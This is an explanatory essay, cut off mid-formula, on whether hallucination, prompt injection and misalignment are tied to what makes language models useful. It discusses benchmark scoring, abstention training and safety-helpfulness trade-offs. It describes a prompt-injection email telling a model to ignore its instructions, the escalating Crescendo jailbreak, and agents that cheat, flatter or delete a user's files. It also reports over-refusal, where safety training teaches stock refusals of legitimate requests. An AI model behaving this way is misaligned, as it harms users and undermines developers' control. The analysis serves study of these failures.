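# Why hallucination, prompt injection and misalignment may be tied to what makes language models useful

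## The claim and what it would mean for it to be true

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for each possible next fragment of text (a token). The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are assistants that work this way. People rely on them for advice, writing, research and programming. The same models also state falsehoods, follow instructions that strangers have hidden in documents, and sometimes act in ways that neither their users nor their makers wanted. Some researchers hold that these failures come from the properties that make the models valuable, so that reducing the failures makes the models less useful. Others attribute this loss of usefulness to current training methods.

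Developers make a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a corpus of trillions of tokens, much of it from the internet. It can then plausibly continue almost any text, whether a recipe or a conspiracy theory, but it has no particular tendency to help the person typing. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant. They train it on examples of good answers, collect ratings of its own answers, and adjust it towards the ones that rate well. They also reward it for results that a computer can check, such as code that passes its tests.

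An agent is a model that takes many steps using tools, such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line. The model writes a command, other software carries it out, and the result comes back as text. The user's request, a web page and a stranger's email therefore all reach the model in the same form.

### Three failures

A hallucination is a plausible statement by a model that is false or has no support; some authors prefer the word confabulation. *The Price of Intelligence*, a 2024 *ACM Queue* article by Russinovich, Salem and colleagues, keeps one in its reference list and labels it as a hallucination. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had supplied a reference to a 2023 paper on prompt injection by "Gu et al.", with a link. No such paper exists, and the link leads to a paper on astrophysics.

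Prompt injection happens when a model wrongly obeys an instruction in material it reads. The same article gives a simple example in which a user asks for a summary of an email about a quarterly meeting. The email ends with a line telling the model to ignore its instructions and reply "I have been hacked!" Some models send that reply. A real attacker would use the planted line to try to steal something valuable.

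Misalignment is behaviour that departs from what the model's users or developers intend, such as cheating on a task, exceeding its authority or flattering the user. It can happen without an attacker. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) discusses a user with an almost full disk who asks an agent to free as much space as possible, assuming that important files will be kept. An agent that deletes them follows the literal request but not the user's intent. Plaut tested 19 models with publicly available parameters on similar tasks with simulated tools, and found that they typically acted at the first opportunity instead of gathering the information they needed.

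### The argument of *The Price of Intelligence*

Russinovich is chief technology officer of Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, and his co-authors, Ahmed Salem, Santiago Zanella-Béguelin and Yonatan Zunger, work on security and research at Microsoft. Their argument starts from three properties of language models.

One is probabilistic modelling. The model's parameters encode an estimate of how likely any piece of text is, as a product of one factor per token:

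P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of the next token given everything before it. Developers fit billions of parameters to trillions of tokens, so the model cannot store its whole corpus word for word. It keeps an imperfect summary, and summarising also lets it handle sentences that nobody has written before.

Applications also usually pick each token at random from the more probable ones, rather than always taking the most probable, because users want varied output. The same question can therefore produce different answers on different runs.

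The last property is the flexibility of language. People can phrase the same request in many ways, and a model that learned to continue text the way people do is, like them, prone to error and misreading.

Russinovich and colleagues derive three risks from these properties. The first is hallucination. A model might recall a fact correctly in 99% of runs and fail in the remaining 1%, which at a million such questions a day is ten thousand wrong answers. Switching off random sampling does not fix this, since the model may instead recall the fact for 99% of phrasings of the question and fail for the rest. The second risk is indirect prompt injection, in which the instruction arrives through material such as an email. They trace it to the lack of any firm separation between instructions and data. The third is the jailbreak, a prompt by the user that gets a model to break its own rules. Pretraining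 on the internet includes a good deal of unsavoury text, and post-training restrains the model reliably only for inputs that resemble the ones it covered.

The paper's most interesting claim concerns jailbreaks. In an attack called Crescendo, the user starts with an innocent request and escalates in small steps, each building on what the model has already agreed to. Salespeople and con artists successfully use the same technique on humans. If the model's basic task is to continue a conversation as a person would, the paper argues, then giving in is "not a bug but a correct system behavior." It concludes that responding like a human conflicts with following ethical guidelines in any language model, however it is built.

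They write that all three risks are inherent in current models, and that hallucination and jailbreaks especially are likely to be inherent in language models in general. Their weaker claim about prompt injection fits their explanation of its cause, because a future architecture might keep instructions and data separate.

They call the problem "significant but surmountable" and recommend designing systems on the assumption that models will fail. Organisations have long built dependable processes out of people who make mistakes and can be tricked, by training and vetting staff, having them check one another, and limiting what each can access. The equivalent safeguards they propose for models are several layers of testing, monitoring, cross-checking by other models, and access controls that hold even when the model misbehaves.

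This argument doesn't establish that language models' failures are tied to their usefulness, for two reasons. First, the article mostly argues that the failures are permanent, and a failure can be permanent without being tied to anything useful. Several of the causes it lists for hallucination don't benefit the user: errors in the training corpus, outdated facts that outnumber newer ones, and a date after which the model has no data. Second, the evidence for permanence is thin. The article cites a study in which GPT-4 hallucinated in 28.6% of cases on a medical task and the older GPT-3.5 in 39.6%. The rate fell between generations, but that is little evidence of where it will stop falling. The article comes closest to showing a real tradeoff in its discussion of safeguards. Detailed information about weapons may suit a history lesson and be harmful elsewhere, so a filter that blocks it will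 also obstruct legitimate users.

The other gap is that a jailbreak is only one route to unwanted behaviour. It follows from the article that post-training places the developers' intentions on top of a broad ability to imitate and pursue tasks, and that those intentions may fail to carry over to situations unlike the training examples, even when nobody is attacking. To cover misalignment, the argument must also include the effect of reward. When developers reward an agent for passing a test or pleasing a rater, they strengthen whatever behaviour earns the reward, which may include cheating or flattery. If the same training also produces the persistence and skill that users pay for, misalignment belongs in the argument alongside the other two failures.

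### How strong a link?

People who say that failure is the price of usefulness may mean any of three things, and the evidence that would refute them differs.

The boldest version of the claim is that the capacity that makes a language model useful is the same one that makes it fail. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave an early statement of it in December 2023, which the programmer Willison reproduced on his blog: "hallucination is all LLMs do." On this view, the model makes up every continuation, and people call one a hallucination only when it is false. This describes the mechanism correctly, but the rate of falsehood can still vary, because the same process can go wrong often or rarely, and a system can check or withhold an output before anyone sees it. Defending the bold version requires showing that whatever removes the false outputs must also remove valuable ones.

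In a 2023 interview, Salesforce's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, OpenAI's chief executive said that much of the systems' value is "heavily related to the fact that they do hallucinate," because they can come up with new ideas. He said that what he called the naive fix, a model that never says anything it is not completely sure of, is possible, but "it won't have the magic that people like so much." Altman is sometimes taken to have said that hallucination cannot be separated from what makes the models useful. But in the same answer he said the goal is a model that is creative when the user wants creativity and factual when the user wants facts. That goal makes sense only if a model can keep its creativity without hallucinating when the user wants facts.

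A more modest version of the claim is that the link comes from training and scoring, which reward the failure along with the useful behaviour. A test that gives one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know" rewards guessing. Ratings by users who enjoy agreement reward flattery. On this version, nothing inside the model makes the failure inseparable from the usefulness, so a different scoring rule should weaken the link. The link could still persist for commercial reasons if customers keep preferring the confident or flattering product.

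The weakest version of the claim is that today's methods happen to damage one property while improving another. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, take this position on harmlessness and helpfulness, and trace the conflict to the training prompts. When a prompt asks only for something dangerous, the safe answers tend to be unhelpful, and over 30% of the responses they sampled to such prompts got the lowest possible helpfulness score. A model trained on this data learns to refuse with a stock phrase. They propose rewriting the prompts so that each mixes a risky element with a legitimate need, which makes it possible for one answer to be both safe and helpful.

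The three versions can each be true of a different failure, or of different parts of one, and they lead to different advice. If the same capacity makes models both useful and prone to failure, buyers have to decide how much of each they will accept and build their systems accordingly. If benchmark scoring causes the failures, the people who run benchmarks can help by changing how they score. If present methods cause them, more time and research funding may be enough to fix them.

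### Moving along the frontier and pushing it outward

Economists describe choices like these with a trade-off frontier, which is the set of best available combinations of two goods, where more of one means less of the other. Suppose developers build five versions of an agent that manages a mailbox, all from the same underlying model. Each version's clean utility is the share of tasks it completes when nobody is attacking it, and its attack success rate is the share of attempted prompt injections it carries out.

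| Version | Clean utility | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 90% | 40% |
| Keyword filter on incoming mail | 70% | 25% |
| Asks the user before sending anything | 80% | 15% |
| Ignores all text from outside | 55% | 1% |
| New training method | 88% | 15% |

This comparison leaves out the last row for now. Going from no safeguard to asking the user lowers utility by ten points and successful attacks by 25 points. Ignoring all outside text lowers both further. These are moves along the frontier, and the best point depends on what the mailbox contains. The keyword filter is not on the frontier, because asking the user gives higher utility and fewer successful attacks. A company that switches from the filter to asking the user will improve both numbers, but only because the filter was a bad option.

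The new training method, by contrast, moves the frontier outward. It gives the same protection as asking the user and lets the agent complete eight more tasks per hundred, a combination no earlier version offered. The agent still completes two fewer tasks per hundred than it would with no safeguard. This loss is an alignment tax, the usefulness a model loses because its developers made it safer. Moving the frontier outward can reduce that tax without eliminating it.

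In these terms, the one-capacity version predicts a final frontier, short of full usefulness with no failures, that no method will cross. A method that moves the current frontier outward shows that it wasn't the final one, but a limit could still lie further out. Even a long run of methods that only move along the frontier wouldn't prove that a limit exists.

Plaut trained four small models to be safer, more helpful, or both, in various orders, and scored them on tasks they had not trained on. The resulting models fell roughly along one line, with helpfulness falling as safety rose, and differences in safety accounted for about 77% of the variation in helpfulness. Training on both goals at once produced another point on the same line. But in the training data, which consisted of recorded attempts at the tasks, safety and helpfulness had almost no correlation. Some attempts scored high on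 both, usually because the agent had looked things up and then offered the user clear options without acting. The existence of good combinations that training did not find is strong evidence against a necessary conflict between safety and helpfulness in these tasks. However, the evidence comes from models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and one standard training technique, and Plaut notes that methods designed for several goals might do better.

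Huang and colleagues report a move off such a line. Their starting model gave harmless answers 46.7% of the time. Training on safety alone raised that to 90.4%, but the share of comparisons it won on helpfulness fell from 50% to 35.9%. Training on safety and helpfulness data together, with the best examples picked from 16 sampled answers per prompt, improved on the starting model in both measures, with 99.5% of answers harmless and 54.4% of helpfulness comparisons won. Sampling 32 or 64 answers brought no further gain. They report that adding their rewritten prompts then brought an average improvement of 4.6% across the goals.

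In both studies the researchers kept the starting model fixed and changed only the training. Comparing two different models doesn't isolate the effect of a safeguard in this way. Suppose next year's mailbox agent completes 95% of its tasks and falls for 10% of attacks. That beats every version in the table on both measures, except the one that ignores all outside text, which is safer but far less useful. The result would show that the old frontier was not a permanent limit, but not that safety no longer reduces usefulness. The new model may have had more data and computing power, and without its safeguards it might have completed 99% of its tasks, a difference that would go unnoticed if nobody tested that version.

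*Safetywashing* (2024) compares dozens of chat models and finds that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general capability and with the computing power used in training. A model may therefore score better on safety only because it is bigger. To isolate a safeguard's effect, researchers need to test the same base model with and without it and measure both usefulness and safety, preferably at several settings of the safeguard so they can plot a curve rather than two points.

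Even when the base model is fixed, people can disagree about whether a new method improves the trade-off between safety and usefulness. *ShallowDefend* (2026), a paper on defences against jailbreaks that unfold over several messages, compares two versions of a new method with older ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, both versions are safer than the older defences at similar helpfulness, so they improve the trade-off. But choosing between the two versions still means trading safety against conversation quality. One gave safe responses 92.9% of the time and scored 5.21 for quality, while the other gave them 90.4% of the time and scored 5.86. On a second model, Qwen3 8B, the strongest older defences came close to the new method after the researchers retuned them. Part of an apparent advance can therefore come from tuning the new method more carefully than the older ones.

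### Useful for what?

One axis of the frontier is usefulness, so its shape depends on which tasks count. A safeguard that ruins a model's fiction but leaves its tax advice intact greatly reduces usefulness if people mostly use the model to write fiction, and barely reduces it if they mostly ask about taxes.

The largest body of data comes from OpenAI, which uses an automated classifier to sort a million ChatGPT messages a month from adult users of its consumer plans. According to *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026), the biggest category in September 2026 was practical guidance, at 28.1%, which includes how-to advice, tutoring, ideas, and questions about health and fitness. Writing made up 21.4%, images and other media 8.8%, and help with programming, mathematics and data analysis 4.6%. About one message in five was a request for information (Southern,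 2026, *ChatGPT Data*). Just under a third of all messages concerned work. Among work messages from the United States, the most common activity was making decisions, at 21.6% (Rijo, 2026, *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions*).

The defence of hallucination as the source of new ideas fits these numbers poorly. Altman assumed that people who want to look something up already have databases for it. Three years after his remark, a fifth of consumer messages are attempts to look something up. The answers to those messages, and much of the practical guidance, such as health advice, are useful only if they are true. The defence is stronger for fiction and brainstorming, which the data include in the broader categories of writing and guidance.

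The consumer figures understate delegated and technical work because OpenAI's *Signals individual data* excludes business accounts and Codex, the company's programming agent. Anthropic's users lean further toward such work. Anthropic's June Economic Index report (2026) sorted conversations in its chat product and in Cowork, an agent for office work, by what they produced. Explanations were the most common at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%; code and other technical output made up about a sixth. The Decoder reports that in Cowork alone, a third of sessions in May 2026 went to business processes and operations, such as combining scattered status updates into one report. An agent doing that job has to read text written by many people, and an attacker can place a prompt injection in that text.

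Counting conversations also gives a recipe the same weight as a working application. Anthropic found that building an app used more than three times as many tokens as the median work conversation, while a typical explanation used about a fifth as many. Work that belongs to better-paid occupations also used more tokens, and users left the most decisions to the model on the outputs that took the most computation. Someone writing a blog post in chat or Cowork typically goes back and forth with Claude 13 times. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the median session that produces a blog post contains a single human prompt, so the user has far fewer chances to catch a mistake before the work is finished.

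## Why models guess when they do not know

Of the three failures, hallucination has the most developed theory. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a *Nature* paper by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, traces it to two causes. Pretraining makes some false statements unavoidable even if the training text contains no errors, and the tests that developers use to compare models then reward guessing. An earlier version appeared in 2025 as the preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

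In their opening example, they asked three assistants what the acronym PGGB stands for, and none searched the web. GPT-5 answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude Sonnet 4.5 named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none admitted uncertainty or asked for context.

### From writing statements to judging them

The text that a model learns to predict in pretraining has no labels marking statements as true or false. Kalai and colleagues work out how many errors such a model must make even if everything in its corpus is true. Their result cannot hold for every possible model, because a program that repeats random training documents word for word makes no errors, and neither does one that always replies "I don't know". But neither program has learned the distribution of language, which is the purpose of pretraining.

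The proof compares writing valid statements with judging whether a given statement is valid. It shows that any model that writes statements can also be used to judge them.

1. Take a finite set of plausible texts and divide it into valid texts, V, and errors, E. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to the texts in E.
2. Build a test for judges. Half of its items come from the training distribution, so they are valid. The other half are errors drawn at random from E, each equally likely.
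3. Turn the model into a judge. If it gives a text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, count that as a verdict of "valid", and otherwise as a verdict of "error". The share of test items this judge gets wrong is err_IIV, where IIV stands for "is it valid".

For any model, the two error rates then satisfy

err ≥ 2 × err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ

The judge can go wrong by accepting an error or rejecting a valid text. It accepts an error only when the model gives that text a probability above 1/|E|. That text makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the model produces it at least twice as often as it appears in the test.

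If the judge rejects valid texts, the model gave each of them a low probability, at most 1/|E|, although together they may make up a sizeable part of the corpus. Suppose the model gives low-probability texts the same total probability as the corpus does. At most |V| of these texts are valid, so the valid ones have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|. The rest of the probability must fall on errors.

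The correction |V|/|E| is small whenever there are far more ways to be wrong than right. The other correction, δ, measures calibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and those texts' share of the corpus. Kalai and colleagues compare it to checking whether a forecaster's average predicted chance of rain matches the share of rainy days.

Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. The penalty for each training text is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If the texts above the threshold had too much or too little total probability, multiplying their probabilities by the same constant, then rescaling all probabilities to sum to one, would lower the penalty. Once training reaches a minimum, no such change can lower the penalty.

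Ignoring abstention for now, a person whose birthday never appears in the corpus has one right date and 364 wrong ones. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the right one. The right date makes up half of the test, so the judge is wrong half the time. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is therefore 2 × ½ − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

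A model may also abstain. Suppose the corpus gives a date for such birthdays nine times in ten and says the date is unknown once in ten. A model that always says "unknown" makes no errors, but it says so ten times as often as the corpus does. This makes δ equal to 0.9, and the bound falls below zero. On such questions, a model can either answer about as often as people do and be wrong, or stop imitating people. Adding "I don't know" to the training text is not enough, because a calibrated model will say it only as often as the text does.

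A model can match the corpus perfectly, and so be calibrated in this sense, yet still invent birthdays it has no information about. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a model which has learned not to hallucinate "should be poorly calibrated". Their preprint reprints OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which are consistent with this conclusion. The pretrained model was well calibrated, and the version that had gone through reinforcement learning was less so.

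The bound holds for any system that developers fit to the distribution of text, whether or not it predicts one word at a time and whatever the design of its neural network. For pretrained models, this supports the view that usefulness and failure share a source. Imitating the whole range of human writing gives the model its breadth, but also forces it to state facts it has no way of knowing.

### Facts that appear only once

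The rate at which a model misclassifies statements as valid or invalid (err_IIV) depends on the kind of fact. Spelling follows patterns, so a model that has seen enough text can tell correct words from misspelt ones. OpenAI's plain-language summary, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), compares this to sorting pet photographs into cats and dogs, which an algorithm can learn to do reliably. Sorting the same photographs by the pets' birthdays would always produce errors, however advanced the algorithm, because birthdays are essentially random.

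For facts without a pattern, the singleton rate, sr, gives the error rate. It is the share of training examples that answer a question the corpus answers exactly once. For example, an obituary may be the only text that gives a person's birthday.

A model could memorise that obituary, but singletons matter because they indicate how much the corpus is missing. Alan Turing devised the underlying estimate. If a fifth of the observations in a sample are things that turned up only once, the next observation has about a one-in-five chance of being something new. A corpus in which many birthdays appear once is therefore missing many others, and no algorithm can do better than chance on those. The proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* chooses the missing birthdays only after training has finished, which makes no difference to the model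 because nothing in its training depended on them.

With N training examples, and at least |E_c| wrong answers to each question, the error rate satisfies the following with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Suppose 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once. With a billion training examples, the two middle terms are about half a percentage point each, so a perfectly calibrated model gets at least 19% wrong. With a million examples, the term containing N grows to about 12 points, which makes the bound much weaker.

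The supplement also describes a hypothetical calibrated model that comes close to this limit. It memorises every birthday in the training data. For other birthdays, it abstains as often as the corpus does and otherwise names a random date. The model has a perfect record of which birthdays it has seen, but it still makes up dates because matching the corpus requires it to answer. So a lack of self-knowledge can't fully explain hallucination.

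Models rarely get country capitals wrong because nearly all of them appear many times in the training data. Their singleton rate is about zero, so the bound does not imply any errors.

A low singleton rate doesn't guarantee accuracy, though. Web pages, CVs and other papers repeat the titles of books and articles, yet invented references have been a prominent kind of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. Their preprint gives a clearer example of a model poorly suited to its task. When asked in ten separate trials how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three. Models process text as tokens, here D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spells the word out and reliably finds one D. Better models can avoid such errors without storing more facts, although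 they take longer to answer.

### When guessing pays

The calibration argument applies to pretrained models, and developers can break calibration in post-training. Whether they gain by doing so depends on how they score the resulting model.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an error costs L points and an abstention earns nothing. If the model's chance of being right is q, answering has an expected score of q − (1 − q)L. This is above zero only if

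q > L/(1 + L)

If an error loses as many points as a correct answer gains, L is 1 and the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. An examiner can get the same effect without penalties by giving partial credit for abstaining. If "I don't know" receives 0.75 points and an error receives none, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

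Under accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, an error and an abstention both score zero. L and the threshold are therefore zero, so any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. On a thousand unknown birthdays, a model that always guesses will score about three points and make about 997 false statements, while a model that always abstains will score zero.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. SWE-bench, a programming test, scores a faulty fix the same as an admission of uncertainty. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Even so, a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4, while one with some factual errors or hallucinations can get 5 or 6.

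Two OpenAI models show how this distorts a comparison. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. The newer GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on the remaining 63.2%. By accuracy alone, o4-mini is the better model, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

The two models may differ in many other ways, but Kalai and colleagues also ran GPT-5-mini with an instruction to make its best guess. It then abstained on only 1.5% of questions. Its accuracy rose by 5.8 points, to 21.8%, and its error rate rose by 55.9 points, to 76.7%. GPT-5-mini's default abstentions had therefore avoided about ten errors for every correct answer they lost. When both models were instructed to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate than o4-mini.

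Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because some questions have no available answer and a model still gains from guessing when its search finds nothing. The theory is weaker as an explanation of what companies do. Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmark scores influence the choice of data, architecture and algorithms throughout development, which is plausible, but they don't compare models that developers selected under different scoring rules. GPT-5-mini's 63% abstention rate shows that a developer can resist the incentive, even when doing so lowers accuracy.

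### What a consistency check costs

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple safeguard on four leading models to see how accuracy scores discourage its use. The model answers a question twice, independently, then judges whether the two answers are consistent. If they are, the user gets the first answer, and otherwise the model abstains. They used all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with default settings and no mention of scoring.

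The paper reports each model's accuracy and its score with an error penalty of 1. That score is accuracy minus the error rate, so subtracting it from accuracy gives the error rate.

| Model | Accuracy, without → with check | Error rate, without → with check | Correct answers lost per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.28 → 0.09 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.44 → 0.14 | 0.23 |
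| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.47 → 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.30 → 0.20 | 0.30 |

GPT-5 lost about one correct answer for every four errors it avoided, and Gemini 3 Pro lost about one for every two. Claude Opus 4.5 could have lost anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4 correct answers per error avoided, because the published scores are rounded. Abstaining at random would remove correct answers and errors in proportion to how often a model gives each, so Gemini 3 Pro would lose about 2.5 correct answers per error avoided, and the other three models a little over one. The check did far better because a model's two answers disagree more often when it is wrong.

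Each ratio in the last column is also the penalty for a false answer, relative to the credit for a correct one, at which the check does as much good as harm. If a false answer does half as much harm as a correct one does good, the check is worth having for every model except Gemini 3 Pro, where it falls just short. If the harm equals the good, the check is worth having for all four. Accuracy does not penalize false answers, so the check lowers every model's score on that measure by between 3 and 13 points.

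The check can't catch a mistake that the model makes twice. With the check on, the models still answered between 9% and 20% of the questions wrongly, each time after judging that their two attempts agreed. It also takes three calls to the model instead of one, and the comparison doesn't account for the extra calls. The check reduces errors but loses some correct answers, though on most of these models it loses few relative to the errors it prevents.

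### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose changing the main benchmarks so that each question states how errors and abstentions count, which they call an open rubric. They prefer this to adding another test to the handful of existing hallucination tests, because the far more numerous benchmarks that reward guessing would outweigh it. With an open rubric, a model can guess when guessing is harmless and abstain when it isn't, as students do when they know an exam's marking scheme.

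They repeated the experiment with open rubrics, and the check now improved every score.

| Model | No penalty for errors, without → with check | Penalty of 1, without → with check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The procedure was different when there was no penalty. The model was instructed never to abstain, so it used its two attempts to pick the better answer. The gains of one or two points there come from having a second attempt, and they don't show that the model can abstain without losing correct answers.

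Stating the penalty also helped without the check. At a penalty of 1, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. Claude Opus 4.5, which by default left about a third of the questions unanswered, raised its accuracy from 0.37 to 0.46 when it was told to guess. These models can therefore adjust how much they guess, but they adjust too little. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering.

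This is good evidence that part of the link between hallucination and usefulness comes from how models are scored. If a test doesn't state its penalty for wrong answers, the developer has to pick one level of caution for everyone. According to the preprint, no single model can then be best for all purposes unless it is always right, but one model could be best at every confidence threshold if the test stated the threshold.

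Outside the test, users rarely say how sure they want the model to be, so it has to infer from the question how much harm a wrong answer could do. Inventing a meaning for an acronym does little harm, for example, but inventing a lift's weight limit could be dangerous. Open rubrics don't test whether a model can make this judgement.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) offer a proof that no training method can eliminate hallucination. They define a world by a function that assigns exactly one correct output to every possible input. A model is a computable function, one that a computer program can carry out, and it hallucinates if it gives the wrong output for at least one input at every stage of its training.

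The proof uses diagonalisation, a technique Georg Cantor introduced to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It lists models at every stage of their training as h₀, h₁, h₂, … and all possible inputs as s₀, s₁, s₂, …. All existing language models fit on one such list. The proof then defines the truth so that the correct output for s₀ differs from h₀'s output, the correct output for s₁ differs from h₁'s, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong at least once. If the correct output for each input sᵢ instead differs from the outputs of all the models from h₀ to hᵢ, every model is wrong infinitely often.

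This proves that for any model there is some possible world in which it is wrong infinitely often. It doesn't prove that a given model is wrong about anything in the actual world, because the proof constructs the correct answers from the models' own outputs. Xu and colleagues also discuss tasks that are hard because the work grows exponentially, such as listing every string of a given length, but a model could recognise such a task and decline it.

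*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) accepts the theorem but disputes its practical importance. Infinitely many inputs can have a tiny total probability. For example, there are infinitely many questions longer than a million words, but almost nobody asks one. Suzuki, He and colleagues prove that with enough training data of good enough quality, a suitable algorithm can bring the probability of hallucination as close to zero as desired. They conclude that if a model hallucinates often in practice, the data or the algorithm is at fault. Their result is compatible with the singleton bound, which applies when the corpus is too small to cover the facts people ask about.

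Kalai and colleagues argue in the preprint that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have been through pretraining alone. As a counterexample, they describe a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and add 3 and 8, and it never hallucinates because it says "I don't know" to anything the database and calculator can't answer. OpenAI also says that hallucinations aren't inevitable, since models can abstain. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk with the same title as the preprint, co-author Vempala (2025) said that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero.

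The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Under the definition in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, "I don't know" counts as a hallucination whenever it isn't the one correct output. But Xu and colleagues concede later in the paper that a model which never answers never hallucinates. They limit their conclusion to "useful" models, defined as those that eventually answer some question outside their training data. They also say their main theorem doesn't apply to models that draw on outside knowledge, such as a database. The calculator program shows that a system can avoid all errors, but hardly anyone would pay for it as an assistant. Neither argument shows how often a broadly useful model must make errors.

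In *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025), Bowen Xu agrees that "I don't know" shouldn't count as an error, but he objects to a system that answers only what it has memorised. A system told that 1 + 1 = 2 and that x × 2 = x + x should be able to work out 1 × 2, which means generalising beyond its training data. Any system's experience is finite, while the situations and tasks it may meet are unlimited, so some of its generalisations will be false. Training a second model to catch the false ones doesn't solve the problem, because that model has to generalise too.

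This ties hallucination to something useful more directly than the diagonal proof does. But a model has options between reciting its training data and answering everything. It can work out 1 × 2, where it is almost certain to be right, and decline to name a stranger's birthday. If it answers whenever its confidence is above some threshold short of certainty, though, it will sometimes be wrong. With a threshold of 90%, even a model that judged its chances of being right perfectly could get up to one in ten of its answers wrong. Raising the threshold removes more of those errors, but also removes the correct answers about which the model was equally unsure.

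## What models lose when they are taught to say they do not know

Developers usually try to make a model cautious through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers and each update makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. In a common scheme, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −1, and "I don't know" earns some value r in between. To maximize its expected reward, the model should answer only if its chance q of being right is above the threshold (1 + r)/2. In practice, the trained model may answer far less often than this threshold implies, or it may never abstain.

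### Raising the reward for abstaining

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two small models with different values of r. They used multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" as a fifth option. The table shows the percentage of questions each version answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined to answer.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite-3.3-2B: correct / wrong / declined | Qwen-3-4B: correct / wrong / declined |
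|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

The first row fits the theory. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so at that threshold a model has no reason to abstain. Qwen gradually becomes more cautious in the later rows. Between the first row and the last, it lost 12.6 correct answers per hundred questions and avoided 29 errors, or about 0.43 correct answers lost per error avoided. The ratio was similar for the consistency check that Kalai and colleagues tested on much larger models. It is about twice as high if the baseline is Qwen before any training, which got 67.5% right and 32.5% wrong when it had no option to abstain.

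Granite went from declining 7% of questions to declining all of them. The test had only about a hundred questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but this change is too large to be sampling error.

On open-ended mathematics problems, by contrast, reward training did not teach Granite to abstain. Before training it said "I don't know" in only 0.03% of cases, so there were almost no abstentions to reward. Afterwards it answered every question, getting 66% right and 34% wrong. Jha and colleagues then tried adding a step before reward training, in which the model learned to imitate "I don't know" on a random 30% of questions. After reward training, this version got 35% right and 26% wrong and declined 39%. They describe this as halving the errors for a loss of about ten points of accuracy, which is true relative to the original model. Compared with the model trained without the imitation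 step, though, it gave 31 fewer correct answers and eight fewer wrong ones per hundred questions. If that model had declined 39% of questions at random, it would have given about 26 fewer correct answers and 13 fewer wrong ones.

### Why training can end in silence

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, offer a mathematical account of the collapse. They represent the decision to answer by a number v, which the model computes for each question. The model answers with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ). If an error costs λ points, answering a question is worth m = q − λ(1 − q) on average. For a single question, training changes v at the rate

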